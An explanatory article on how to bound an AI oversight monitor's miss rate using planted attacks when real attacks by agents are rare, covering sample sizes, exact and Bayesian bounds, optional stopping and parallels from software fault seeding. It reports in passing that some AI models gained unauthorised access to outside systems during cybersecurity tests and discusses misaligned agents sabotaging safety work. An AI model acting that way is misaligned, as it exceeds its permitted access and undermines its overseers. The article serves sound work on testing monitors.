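# Bounding an AI monitor's miss rate with planted attacks when real attacks are rare

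## Why a monitor is tested with planted attacks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps. It runs commands, edits files, reads the results and chooses what to do next. AI companies use agents for a growing share of their internal work, including safety research and training new models. A transcript is the log of what an agent wrote and did during one task. A monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads transcripts and flags the suspicious ones.

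Companies run monitors because a misaligned model, one that doesn't behave as its developer intended, could use its access to do damage. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, mentions one such harm, sabotage of a company's own efforts to understand the risks of AI. Anyone who relies on a monitor will want to know what share of attacks it misses, but this is hard to measure because real attacks are very rare.

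### From score to alert

A monitor typically scores each transcript and flags those that reach a threshold. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) describes a simple version, in which "scanners" look for flaws in benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) rather than for attacks. A scanner grades each transcript from 0, no evidence of a flaw, to 3, a clear flaw that affects whether the agent passes the task, and flags grades of 2 or more. Any monitor's threshold involves a tradeoff. Lowering this one to 1 would catch at least as many real flaws but would also flag transcripts where the evidence is merely ambiguous.

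When the monitor flags a transcript, an alert goes either to another filter or directly to a person. Human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. In the arrangement that GovAI examines, all of this happens offline, after the agent has acted. Later filters can discard transcripts that the monitor flagged, so people may read a smaller share of the attacks than the monitor flags, and the miss rate of the whole pipeline can be higher than the monitor's.

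### The table behind the rates

Every transcript is either an attack or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not, which gives four counts. The invented figures below are for a company whose agents produce 10 million transcripts, 5 of which are real attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,995 | 9,999,995 |
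| Total | 10,004 | 9,989,996 | 10,000,000 |

Five rates follow from the table:

- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of attacks that the monitor fails to flag. Here it is 1 in 5, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, 4 in 5 or 80%. It always equals one minus the miss rate. Some authors, Mohl and colleagues among them, call it sensitivity.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags: 10,000 of 9,999,995, or about 0.1%.
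- Prevalence is the share of all transcripts that are real attacks. Here it is 5 in 10 million, or one in two million.
- Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are real attacks: 4 of 10,004, or about 0.04%.

At this prevalence, a monitor can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. If it wrongly flags only one harmless transcript in a thousand, its reviewers read 2,500 false alarms for each real attack. The two measures are easy to confuse, but the false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that are flagged, while precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. Precision is low here because nearly all the alerts come from harmless transcripts.

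Overall accuracy, the share of transcripts that the monitor classifies correctly, is nearly useless when attacks are so rare. If 10 million transcripts included five attacks, a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 9,999,995 transcripts correctly and miss every attack.

### Why real traffic cannot supply the miss rate

No company has the full table for its own traffic. Suppose its reviewers read all 10,004 alerts and judge each one correctly. They then know that the monitor caught 4 attacks, raised 10,000 false alarms and left 9,989,996 transcripts unflagged, but they don't know how many of the unflagged transcripts are attacks. If 40 were attacks instead of 1, the miss rate would be 91% instead of 20%, but the reviewers would see the same alerts.

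Hand-labelling a random sample of transcripts would find too few attacks to estimate the monitor's miss rate well. With 5 attacks in 10 million transcripts, a sample of 10,000 contains 0.005 attacks on average. About 199 in 200 such samples would contain no attacks, and so give no information about the miss rate. The company would have to label two million transcripts to expect even one attack. Labelling all 10 million would yield only five, and a miss rate estimated from five attacks can only be a multiple of 20%.

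Statisticians face the same problem when studying fraud and rare diseases. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a paper on testing classifiers when one class is extremely rare, treats purely random sampling as a poor use of labelling effort and favours samples that concentrate on the most informative items. Mohl and colleagues similarly drew a large share of their sample from transcripts that the scanners had flagged, then reweighted the results to estimate rates for the whole set. They still had trouble finding as many confirmed flaws as they wanted.

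The method would presumably help less with attacks as rare as one in two million. Labelling extra transcripts just below the threshold can find attacks that the monitor nearly flagged. But an attack with a very low score is among millions of harmless transcripts with equally low scores, so the score can't help the sampler find it.

Real attacks may be even rarer than one in two million. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts after learning that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. That is about one known incident per 120 million transcripts, though the search covered only one sort of harm and could have missed incidents. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran its monitor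 for five months over tens of millions of internal coding transcripts, and SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reports that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. That result could mean that there were no such attacks or that the monitor missed them all.

A company can also check whether its monitor flagged the transcripts in which employees noticed bad behaviour without its help. OpenAI says that its monitor flagged all of them. GovAI replies that this shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases. The objection seems right to the extent that cases obvious to a person are also obvious to a monitor, since the comparison would then leave out the attacks that the monitor is most likely to miss.

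### Planted attacks as the substitute

A planted attack, also called a synthetic attack, is a constructed transcript that the tester knows is harmful and feeds to the monitor to see whether it raises a flag. If the tester feeds in 200 planted attacks and the monitor misses 20, the miss rate in the test is 10%. According to GovAI, both OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors this way. GovAI knew of no other company that had published information about its offline monitoring.

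Planting attacks removes the shortage of them and also helps with labelling. Mohl and colleagues warn that long transcripts are hard to grade and that their human graders may have missed flaws. A tester who built the attack already knows it is there and does not need a grader to find it.

The same researchers also altered tasks to produce artificial flaws and used these to develop the scanners, but they measured performance only on naturally occurring transcripts. They could do this because benchmark flaws, though uncommon, occur often enough that a few hundred labelled transcripts will contain some. A company looking for sabotage by its own agents mostly can't do the same, because real sabotage is too rare.

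The drawback of planted attacks is that getting from "20 misses in 200" to a statement about real attacks takes two separate inferences.

One inference generalizes from the 200 planted attacks to all the attacks that the same construction process could have produced. Another 200 from that process might have given 14 misses or 27, and ordinary statistics describes how far such results are likely to be from the long-run rate. The other inference generalizes from planted attacks to real ones. It depends on a judgement that real attacks resemble planted ones enough for the monitor to miss both about as often.

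The statistician W. Edwards Deming drew a closely related distinction in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975). He starts from the "frame", the collection of identifiable units from which an investigator draws a sample. An enumerative study measures how many units in the frame have some property, such as how much ore of a given grade a ship is carrying. An analytic study predicts how a process will perform in future, for example to help decide which variety of wheat to plant.

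Deming distinguishes the two kinds of study by imagining that the entire frame has been examined. For the ore, a complete examination settles the question, apart from measurement error. For the wheat, complete results from last year's fields are still inconclusive, because next year's weather and soil will differ. Running the monitor on every attack that the construction process could produce would likewise settle the miss rate for planted attacks, but not the miss rate for next month's real attacks.

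Deming says that no statistical method can extrapolate to patients, climates or voltages outside the range of the test, and that only knowledge of the subject can close that gap. He quotes an airline that promised to have tested nine aircraft "under all conditions" before they entered service, and asks how past tests could cover every future condition.

He accepts that such extrapolation can sometimes be useful. In two years of tests on a railway that carried iron ore pellets, the number of loaded cars in a train had little correlation with the average weight of pellets per car. This result was useful for planning because the railway's engineers and accountants were confident that the next years would be similar. They were confident because they knew the railway, and statistical theory could not have given them that confidence. Extrapolating in the same way for a monitor would require knowing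 how AI agents misbehave, and there are few real cases to learn from. Anthropic describes a related task, building evaluations that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in deployment, as an open research problem.

### What a confidence bound covers

Test results often include a 95% upper bound on the miss rate, calculated by a method that, over repeated tests, gives a bound below the true miss rate at most 5% of the time. The true miss rate here is the rate for attacks of the planted kind, so the bound accounts only for the uncertainty from testing a sample of those attacks.

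Suppose that a monitor misses 2% of the attacks that a construction process produces and 30% of real attacks. As the tester plants more attacks, the upper bound settles towards 2%. A test with a hundred thousand planted attacks would be extremely precise about the 2% and would bring the tester no closer to the 30%. (How fast the bound tightens is a matter of sample size.)

A difficulty mismatch is a difference between planted and real attacks in how hard they are for the monitor to detect. The test understates the real miss rate if planted attacks are easier to detect, and overstates it if they are harder. Overstating is the safer error, since an upper bound from harder attacks still holds for the easier real ones. For an upper bound, it is therefore enough to argue that planted attacks are at least as hard to detect as real ones, even if they differ in other respects. That argument still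 requires a judgement about attacks that hardly anyone has seen.

The miss rate on planted attacks can differ from the miss rate on real ones even when every planted attack is realistic. A monitor might miss 1% of one kind of attack and 21% of another. A test with equal numbers of each would give a miss rate of 11%, but if nine in ten real attacks were of the harder kind, the real miss rate would be 19%. Separate results for each kind would let a reader recalculate the overall miss rate for a different mix, which a single overall percentage does not allow.

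The statistical inference requires the tested attacks to be a random sample from some definable set. Testers who write attacks by hand and keep the ones they find interesting have what Deming calls a judgment sample. He says a rate estimated from such a sample is worth no more than "the reputation of the man that signs the report". A formula will still return a bound, but the bound won't describe any clear population.

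Deming is less critical of judgment samples when they are used for comparisons. He points out that much scientific knowledge comes from patients who happened to be in a particular clinic and from fields that happened to be convenient. By the same reasoning, a tester learns something about two monitors if one flags far more of a hand-picked set of attacks than the other, even though neither percentage reliably estimates recall on real attacks.

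### Precision and prevalence

Planted attacks fill in the top (attack) row of the table, so they provide evidence about recall and the miss rate. They do not by themselves give precision, because precision depends on the ratio of attacks to harmless transcripts, which the tester chooses.

Take the monitor that flags 180 of 200 planted attacks and 0.1% of harmless transcripts. If the test includes 10,000 harmless transcripts, it raises about 10 false alarms, and its precision (the share of alerts that are attacks) is 95%. With a million harmless transcripts, the same monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms, and its precision drops to 15%. In the traffic of the earlier table, with 5 real attacks in 10 million transcripts, its precision would be under 0.05%.

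By contrast, real traffic gives quite a good estimate of the false-positive rate. When nearly every transcript is harmless, the share of all traffic that the monitor flags is almost exactly its false-positive rate. In the table, the two differ by no more than 0.05 per cent of their value.

Prevalence is harder to estimate because the number of planted attacks depends on the tester's budget, not on how many real attacks occur. Recall can help indirectly. If reviewers have confirmed 4 real attacks among the alerts and recall on real attacks is 80%, the best guess at the total is 4 divided by 0.8, or 5. This calculation uses recall measured on the planted attacks, so it depends on how closely they resemble real ones. It also needs at least one confirmed attack, because with none the estimate is zero whatever the recall.

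## How many planted attacks are needed: the case of a benchmark transcript scanner

Mohl and colleagues built their scanners to find flaws in benchmarks. To test the scanners, they had to work out how many known cases are needed to measure recall, as anyone testing a monitor must. An appendix to their July 2026 paper gives the calculation, which applies almost unchanged to planted attacks.

### What labelled cases reveal about recall

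Only transcripts with a real flaw provide information about a scanner's recall. If graders read 1,000 transcripts and find flaws in 20, only those 20 can be used to estimate recall. Mohl and colleagues therefore plan around the number of labelled positives, meaning transcripts in which graders have confirmed a flaw.

With n labelled positives and a true recall of r, about 95% of repeated tests will give an estimate within 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) of the true recall. With 100 positives, this margin is about 10 percentage points for a recall of 50% and 7 points for a recall of 85%. (The paper gives 8.5 points for 85%, which is the margin for a recall of 75%, but its lower bound of 77.8% for the same case fits a margin of about 7.) Halving the margin takes four times as many positives because n is under a square root.

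Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 positives and calculated that they would have to screen about 1,000 transcripts if the prevalence was 10%. Their graders read 742 transcripts from the test set and confirmed 111 flaws of four types. The most common type accounted for 62 and the rarest for 10. The better of the two scanners flagged nine of the ten flaws of the rarest type, but its estimated recall for that type was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%. The estimate was below 90% because the graders had read a smaller share of the unflagged transcripts than of the flagged ones, so reweighting gave the missed flaw more weight.

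A tester can get 100 positives by planting 100 attacks, which is enough to distinguish a monitor that misses 15% of planted attacks from one that misses 40%. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1% takes more attacks and a different calculation.

### When the monitor misses nothing

The formula above fails for a monitor that catches every planted attack. If the tester substitutes the observed recall of 100% for r, the margin is zero no matter how small the test is, so three catches in three attempts would establish perfect recall.

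Let p be the monitor's miss rate on attacks of the planted kind, and suppose the n tests are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds on another. Tests that use near-copies of a single attack would not be independent. The monitor catches each attack with probability 1 − p, so it catches all n with probability (1 − p)^n.

A monitor that misses 10% of attacks will catch one planted attack 90% of the time, two in a row 81% of the time, and 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time. A monitor with a higher miss rate would catch all 29 even less often. If a monitor does catch all 29, the tester can therefore rule out a miss rate of 10% or more. When the miss rate really is that high, this procedure wrongly rules it out at most 5% of the time.

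To find the number of tests for any other miss rate, set the probability of a clean run to 0.05 and solve for n:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The tester rounds n up to a whole number. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. Equivalently, after n tests with no misses, the exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons remember it when a report on more than 30 patients gives a complication rate of zero.

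| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no misses | Rule of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

Making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, applies the same arithmetic to tests in which evaluators try to make a model produce harmful output. The largest of the eight public test suites it reviews has 2,100 items. Even if a model passed every item, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful output would be 0.14%, so none of the eight suites could support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%. Each planted attack on a monitor probably costs more to produce than one of these prompts, because it is a whole transcript of an agent at work.

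Mohl and colleagues use the same equation to decide how many transcripts of a benchmark a grader must read, finding no flaws, before concluding that flaws affect fewer than 5% of them. A grader who notices every flaw must read 59, but one who notices only half must read 119, because the chance that a transcript contains a flaw the grader notices falls from 5% to 2.5%. The paper also gives 99 and 199 for a flaw rate of 2.5%, but those figures fit a rate of 3%. For 2.5% they should be 119 and 239. A tester with planted attacks can use the smaller number for each rate, since there is no grader to overlook an attack.

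### When the monitor misses a few

The rule of three applies only when the scanner misses none of the planted attacks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this as one of the rule's main shortcomings, because the calculation is no longer simple once even one event is observed.

The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, covers the general case by the same logic. Suppose that the monitor misses k of n planted attacks. The bound is the miss rate at which a result this good or better, meaning k misses or fewer, would have a probability of exactly 5%. For one miss, the tester adds the probability of no misses to the probability of exactly one and solves

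(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

More misses add more terms on the left, and people usually use software to find p. Supporting a 1% bound takes 299 tests with no misses, 473 with one miss or 628 with two. For small miss rates, shortcuts like the rule of three give a bound of about 4.7/n after one miss and 6.3/n after two.

When the test is small, each miss raises the upper bound substantially. If the monitor misses one of 299 planted attacks, the observed miss rate is only 0.3%, but the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 1.6%. With two misses it is 2.1%. When a test has many misses, the bound is proportionally closer to the observed rate. The monitor in the earlier example that missed 20 of 200 attacks has an observed miss rate of 10% and an upper bound of about 14%.

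### Good monitors that fail the test

The sample sizes above limit the chance that a bad monitor passes, but they don't ensure that a good one will, so a tester who plans with only the first table is likely to be disappointed.

Suppose a company plants 299 attacks to show that its monitor misses fewer than 1% of planted attacks, and the monitor's true miss rate is 0.5%. The probability that it catches all 299 is 0.995^299, or about 22%. Otherwise, it misses at least one and the company can't make its claim. To have an 80% chance of catching all 299, the monitor would need a true miss rate of about 0.075%, less than a thirteenth of the 1% limit.

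The remedy is to plant more attacks and allow some misses. Under every plan in the following table, a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing, so a pass supports a 1% upper bound on the miss rate.

| Planted attacks | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
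| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 1,941 | 12 | 82% | Over 99% |

A test's power is the chance that the monitor passes it. For a monitor that misses 0.5% of attacks, good power requires more than six times the minimum number of planted attacks, while 473 are enough for one that misses 0.1%. The number needed therefore depends on the monitor's true miss rate, which the tester doesn't know beforehand and may have to guess from a small pilot test.

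A failed 299-test plan is also weak evidence that the monitor is bad. A monitor that misses 0.5% of attacks fails the plan 78% of the time, and one that misses 1% fails it 95% of the time, so a failure hardly distinguishes the two. After a failure, the tester can report the new upper bound, which is 1.6% for one miss.

Comparing two monitors is even harder. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a harm rate of 0.5% in one model and 1% in another. The same calculation applies to the miss rates of two monitors if each faces its own set of planted attacks. Running both monitors on the same attacks might reduce the number needed, because the tester could then look only at the attacks on which they disagree.

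### Why the plan has to come first

The 5% in a 95% upper bound is an error rate over many repetitions of the same test, so the bound depends on what the tester would have done had the results come out differently. Two testers with identical results can therefore get different bounds. Suppose each planted 150 attacks, and the monitor caught the first 149 and missed the last. A tester who had decided in advance to plant exactly 150 gets an upper bound of 3.1%. A tester who had decided to continue until the first miss gets 2.0%, a bound calculated from how often a bad monitor would catch at least 149 attacks before missing one.

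This dependence on the plan matters when a tester extends a test that is going badly. Suppose a tester plants 299 attacks and passes the monitor if it misses none. If it fails, the tester plants more attacks, up to a total of 473, and passes it if it has missed only one in total. If it fails again, the total goes up to 628 and the monitor passes with two misses. Each of the three standards is valid by itself, passing a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% about 5% of the time, but used in succession they pass it about 9% of the time. The problem is worse if the tester instead discards each failed test and plants another 299 attacks, which gives such a monitor about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

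*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, describes the same practice in road safety tests, where testers extend a test because it has produced too many events to pass. Statisticians call this optional stopping. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating game-playing AI agents, reports 2,000 simulated evaluations in which the true effect was set to zero. An evaluator who checked the results continuously and stopped at the first favourable one would have claimed an effect in 61% of the evaluations. Half of those claims came within the first 59 hands of play.

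Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary significance test, with no limit on its length, will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one. They add that AI practitioners often work with just 10 to 50 test cases and decide along the way which to add and when to stop.

If the standard is no misses in 299 planted attacks, the tester can safely stop at the first miss, because the monitor has already failed. But as the example of the 150 attacks showed, the tester can't then analyze the shortened test as if its length had been fixed in advance.

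The monitor also needs to stay fixed. Mohl and colleagues froze their scanners before scoring them on a held-out test set. If a company revises its monitor after each miss and then reruns the same planted attacks, a clean run mostly shows that the revisions worked on those attacks. The company needs newly built attacks to bound the revised monitor's miss rate. Kaur recommends that evaluators publish their sampling strategy and decision criteria before deciding on deployment. An outsider could then check that a reported total of 299 attacks was the number planned.

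### Tests that allow continuous looks

A tester who wants to decide along the way can use a method designed for that. The best-known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. More recent "anytime-valid" methods keep their error guarantee no matter when the tester looks at the results or stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them as a bet against the hypothesis being tested. The game is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

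The simplest construction in Zhou and colleagues, applied to a monitor, tests the hypothesis that the monitor misses at least 1% of planted attacks. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true miss rate is 0.5%. Each caught attack multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.99, a gain of about 0.5%, and each miss multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, which halves it. If the monitor does miss 1% or more, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and claim a miss rate below 1%, with the usual 5% risk of error.

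This freedom requires more planted attacks. Reaching 20 without a miss takes 595, about twice the 299 of the fixed plan, and each miss adds about 138. But one miss does not end the test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% would need about 1,940 attacks on average to reach 20, almost the same as the fixed plan that allows 12 misses, and the tester would never have to declare a failure and start again. This approach seems a good choice for a company that can keep producing new attacks and doesn't know how good its monitor is.

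Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from a fixed-size test instead. After each result, the tester calculates the probability that the full test would reject the hypothesis, assuming the hypothesis is true for the remaining results, and stops once this probability is high enough. Holmes and Walker report near-optimal power and substantially smaller samples when the hypothesis is false.

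The guarantee is more reliable with some methods than with others. *AV-AIVAT* ran two continuous monitoring methods on its simulated evaluations, each for the full 5,000 hands. One made no false claims, while the other, which relies on a large-sample approximation, made them in 10.4% of cases.

### Bayesian and Wilson bounds

For small samples, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead of the exact binomial bound. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reach much the same conclusion for tests of language models and call the exact interval too wide in practice.

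Both groups mainly criticize the normal approximation, which was used to calculate the margin for recall at the start of this section. Brown and colleagues show how erratic it can be when the true rate is 0.5%. Its nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 tests, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. Coverage drops because the interval calculated from a single observed event now ends just below 0.5%, so a very common result produces an interval that misses the true rate. Mohl and colleagues, who use this approximation for planning, warn that it may understate the uncertainty when flaws are extremely rare or scanners extremely precise.

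A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible miss rates before the test. The uniform prior treats every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n planted attacks and no misses, the probability that the miss rate exceeds u is (1 − u)^(n + 1). This is the expression from the zero-miss derivation with one extra test, so a 1% bound takes 298 clean tests instead of 299.

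The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the spread from each candidate miss rate, not from the observed one, so it still has a nonzero width when the observed rate is zero. If the monitor catches all n planted attacks, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 2.71/(n + 2.71).

| Method | Upper bound, no misses in 299 | Upper bound, 20 misses in 200 | Clean tests needed for a 1% bound |
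| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact binomial | 1.00% | 14.2% | 299 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.99% | 14.1% | 298 |
| Wilson | 0.90% | 14.0% | 268 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.64% | 13.9% | 191 |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 13.5% | 1 |

With 20 misses, the choice of method hardly matters because the methods agree to within a percentage point. But a good monitor will often have no misses, and then the methods differ a good deal.

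The case for Wilson is weaker here than in the work that recommends it. Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations draw the true accuracy evenly from 0% to 100%, so few of them resemble a monitor that almost never misses. Brown and colleagues study two-sided intervals, note that one-sided ones behave differently, and describe "disturbing downward spikes" in Wilson's coverage very close to 0% and 100%. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has no misses in 268 tests 6.8% of the time, so the one-sided Wilson bound falls below the true rate more often than the intended 5%. Planting 31 more attacks would remove this small excess. For a safety claim based on few or no misses, the exact bound seems the better choice.

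The Jeffreys prior, which gives extra weight to miss rates near 0% and 100%, produces a much lower bound than the uniform prior. Statisticians call both "noninformative". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can give conflicting advice when there are no events to count, and recommends building a prior from what the analyst knows. That is sensible for a private decision, but it makes a published safety claim rest partly on the tester's beliefs. A prior equivalent to having already seen 98 catches and no misses would cut the number of clean tests needed for a 1% bound from 298 to 200, and a reader who did not share that prior would have no reason to accept the result.

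A Bayesian bound gives the probability that the miss rate is below a given value, which people often mistakenly think an ordinary bound does. Suppose a reader thinks a monitor's miss rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1%, then learns that the monitor caught all 299 planted attacks. That result is about 4.5 times as likely if the miss rate is 0.5%. The reader should now be about 82% confident that the rate is 0.5%, even though the ordinary 95% upper bound is just under 1%. By Kaur's calculation, shifting the odds between these two rates by a factor of ten takes 458 planted attacks with no misses.

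Bayesian bounds don't solve the problem of stopping rules either, although they can appear to. With a uniform prior, one miss in 150 gives an upper bound of 3.1% whether or not the tester had planned to stop at the first miss. The tester's beliefs may be consistent, but the guarantee about repeated tests is still lost, because a company that stops when the bound looks good will publish too many bounds that are too low. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports a similar finding about Bayes factors, the Bayesian measure of evidence between two hypotheses. Contrary to common belief, they are immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

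Statistical software can introduce a smaller discrepancy because it usually returns a two-sided 95% interval. That interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, so its upper limit is a 97.5% bound. For 299 clean tests, the exact two-sided interval ends at 1.2%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 1.0%.

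## Planted bugs in software testing: do they resemble real ones?

Software testers plant bugs in programs to estimate how many real bugs their tests miss. For about fifty years, they have faced the question of whether planted bugs are as easy to catch as real ones, and AI companies face the same question about planted attacks. Real bugs are common enough to collect by the hundred, so researchers have been able to compare them with planted ones directly. Nobody can yet do that well for attacks by AI agents.

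### Estimating how many bugs remain

Around 1970 Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting known errors in a program before testing it. The share of planted errors that the testers find then estimates the share of real errors they find.

Suppose a developer plants 100 bugs, and testers find 80 of them along with 40 real bugs. If they also found 80% of the real bugs, then:

total real bugs = 40 / 0.80 = 50

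real bugs remaining = 50 − 40 = 10

This is the same division that gave an estimate of 5 real attacks from 4 confirmed attacks and 80% recall. The Simon Fraser University lecture page *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives students a similar problem and repeats a warning that developers may forget to remove the planted faults.

The estimate is rough even if planted and real bugs are equally easy to find. If the program has 50 real bugs and testers have an independent 80% chance of finding each bug, planted or real, the standard error of the estimated total is about 4, which is small compared with 50 but large compared with the about 10 real bugs that remain. Planting more bugs would help only a little. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error would be about 3.5, because the number of real bugs the testers find would still vary by chance.

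Wrongly assuming that real and planted bugs are equally hard to find can cause a much larger error. Suppose testers who find 80% of the planted bugs find only 40% of the real ones. The 40 real bugs they found are then 40% of 100, so 60 remain instead of the estimated 10. If real bugs are easier to find than planted ones, fewer than 10 remain.

| Share of real bugs found | Real bugs in total | Real bugs remaining |
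| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 42 | 2 |
| 80%, as for planted bugs | 50 | 10 |
| 60% | 67 | 27 |
| 40% | 100 | 60 |

The testers have the same results in every row, 80 planted bugs and 40 real ones, so they can't tell from the test which row they are in.

### Comparing planted bugs with real ones

Knight and Ammann (1985) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*. They took 17 Pascal programs that programmers had written independently to do the same job, and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured how hard an error was to find by its mean time to failure, the average time the program runs before the error makes it fail.

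A later summary of the experiment, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, reports that both the planted errors and those the original programmers had made by accident included some that were easy to find and others that were arbitrarily hard. The summary treats this as support for the assumption that planted and real errors are about equally difficult. The support seems weak, because two groups of errors can cover the same range of difficulty and still differ on average. For example, if 90% of planted errors are easy but only half of real ones are, testers will find a larger share of the planted ones.

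Two other assumptions failed outright. Errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, so matching a planted error to a real one by type does not ensure that they match in difficulty. A planted error also occasionally corrected a real one, although Mills's method assumes that errors don't interfere with each other. (Interference of this kind is not a concern for a monitor if each planted attack is a separate transcript.)

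Twenty years later, *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared real bugs with bugs that people had planted by hand and bugs that a program had generated. The program made small changes to the code, such as deleting a statement, swapping one arithmetic operator for another or negating the condition in an "if" statement. Researchers call the altered versions mutants.

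The 38 real bugs all came from Space, a program of about 5,900 lines developed at the European Space Agency. The hand-planted bugs came from seven programs of 137 to 513 lines. Hutchins, Foster and colleagues had planted them for an earlier study, *Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria*, and tried to make them realistic. Andrews and colleagues generated mutants of all eight programs. For each program, they drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each and recorded the share of the bugs and the share of the mutants that each suite caught.

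In Space, the suites caught an average of 77% of the real bugs and 75% of the mutants, a difference too small to matter in practice. In the other seven programs, they caught 63% to 93% of the hand-planted bugs and 90% to 99% of the mutants, an average gap of 22 percentage points. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants are about as easy to find as real bugs and that hand-planted bugs are harder. On average, 14% of the available individual tests caught a given real bug in Space, compared with 3.5% for a hand-planted bug in the smaller programs.

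The hand-planted bugs were probably harder because of how Hutchins and colleagues chose them. Of the bugs that developers suggested, the team discarded about 38% because too many tests caught them and only 18% because they were too hard to catch. If planted bugs are harder to catch than real ones, Mills's method would overestimate the number of real bugs remaining. Similarly, discarding planted attacks that seem too easy would raise a monitor's measured miss rate, and discarding those that seem unfairly hard would lower it.

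The evidence that hand-planted bugs are harder to catch than real ones is limited because no program in the study contained both. Space, the program with the real bugs, is more than ten times as long as any of the others, and its mutants were also harder to catch. The suites caught 77% of Space's real bugs and an average of about 74% of the hand-planted bugs in the seven smaller programs. Because these rates are so close, the conclusion depends on the single-test figures and on using mutants to adjust for differences between the programs. Andrews and colleagues asked for replications on other programs with real bugs.

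*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) describes one replication that reached the opposite result. Namin and Kakarla used a different tool to generate mutants of Space and found only a weak correlation between the share of mutants and the share of real bugs that test suites caught. So even for the same program and the same real bugs, the conclusion about planted bugs can depend on the tool that makes them.

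Just and colleagues studied a much larger collection, with 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs and about 230,000 mutants. For each real bug, they had a test suite that missed it and a second suite that caught it, identical except for one added or changed test. If the second suite also caught a mutant that the first had missed, they counted the real bug as "coupled" to mutants. A developer who added tests until they caught every mutant would have had a good chance of also catching a coupled bug.

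The study found that 73% of the real bugs were coupled to mutants, or planted bugs. This was partly because some new tests ran more of the program. When the new test ran code that the old suite had never run, the improved suite caught more mutants in 94% of comparisons, compared with 59% when the test ran no new code.

In a separate experiment with about 35,000 automatically generated test suites, those that caught more mutants were also more likely to catch the real bug. This is good evidence for using mutants to decide which of two test suites is better. But Mills's estimate requires that a suite which catches 80% of the mutants also catches about 80% of the real bugs, and a correlation can't establish that. Deming's distinction between using a hand-picked sample to compare two things and using it to estimate a rate applies here too.

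The real bugs that researchers use for comparison are also a biased sample. Andrews and colleagues used bugs that developers had already found and corrected. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 apparent bug fixes and kept the 357 bugs that they could reproduce with a test and isolate from other changes. Bugs that nobody has found are missing from these collections, and they are presumably harder to find on average. Planted bugs could therefore match the known real bugs and still be easier to find than the undiscovered ones. Any comparison of planted attacks with known incidents has the same limitation.

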